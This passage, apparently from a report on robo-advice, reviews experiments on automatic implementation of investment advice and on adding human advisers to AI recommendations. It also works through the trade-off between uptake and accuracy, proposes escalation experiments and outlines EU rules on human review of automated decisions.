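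Advice and automatic implementation both led to better portfolios, and automatic implementation did better on most measures. It was worth almost £7.50 more to the average investor than investing alone. In the final week, 38% of people who invested alone held all their money in cash, compared with 25% of those with advice and 0.4% of those with automatic implementation. The people with automatic implementation also visited the platform most often, so they had not simply forgotten about their money.

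When a system decides every case automatically and a person can overrule it, the person rather than the system has to notice which cases need her attention. This design puts good advice into effect even when inertia would have kept people from acting on it, but the same inertia would keep them from stopping bad advice. The experiment could not test that danger, because the algorithm had the market's rules and its recommendations were the best available for each investor. If a real robo-adviser misestimated a customer's attitude to risk, the mistake would take effect automatically unless the customer intervened.

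### Offering a human contact

*Transparency Features in Robo-Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026), a working paper, reviews the effects of adding explanations, performance figures or human oversight to automated advice. Its empirical claims rest on seven studies. In one of them, Sele and Chugunova found that people took up automated recommendations more often when a human was in the loop, but that the resulting decisions were less accurate.

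The savings-bank study also suggests higher uptake, but its estimate for accuracy was too uncertain to show a loss. Even a small loss of accuracy can cancel a much larger rise in uptake. Suppose customers deciding alone are right 65% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If customers follow the AI's advice in 60% of cases, regardless of whether it is right, their decisions are right 74% of the time. Now suppose a banker has the final say on the advice, and customers follow it in 75% of cases, but its accuracy falls to 77%. Their decisions are still right 74% of the time, and the bank also has to pay the banker.

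How an adviser presents its record also matters. Jonaityte describes experiments by You and colleagues in which a simple summary of an algorithm's past performance raised trust without reducing advice-taking, while a detailed version led people to take less advice. Daschner and Obermaier found that bad advice sharply reduced people's willingness to trust an algorithm, but near-perfect advice did not raise it much above a moderate starting point. If bank customers react the same way, handing over the cases an AI would get wrong could protect their trust in the cases it keeps. The cost rule leaves out this argument for escalation because it weighs each error separately.

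None of these experiments randomised whether an AI could escalate a case to a human adviser. Lambrecht and colleagues mention a related study, by Greig and colleagues, of a hybrid firm that uses software to manage portfolios and randomly matches clients with human advisers of varying quality. Random matching can show how much it matters which adviser a client gets, but not which cases the software should pass on.

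Jonaityte proposes experiments on escalation that would compare a human contact who is easy to find and use with one who is nominally available but hard to reach. These would test handoffs that the customer starts. To test handoffs that the AI starts, a bank could assign customers to one of three groups: advice from the AI alone, AI advice that a banker always reviews, and AI advice that a banker reviews only when the AI's confidence is low. Results from the second group would show the full effect of human involvement, and results from the third would show how much of that effect remains at a much lower cost. The bank would also need to compare the AI's unreviewed advice in the first and third groups, to see whether customers treat it differently when they know that other cases went to a person.

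### Rules on human review

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions that rely solely on automated processing. Jonaityte describes its safeguards as including human intervention and the ability to contest a decision. These safeguards mainly let the customer ask for a handoff to a person after the system has decided, so the handoff doesn't depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty.

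The EU's AI Act, which takes effect in stages, places duties on providers. Yang and colleagues summarise its Article 14 as requiring that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, in order to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. People can oversee a system without deciding each case, so a bank could organise this oversight through deferral, spot checks or a right to overrule. Investment advice also falls under the MiFID II directive, which obliges firms to check that their recommendations suit the customer. Accuracy figures don't measure this, since a well-constructed portfolio can still carry more risk than its owner wants.
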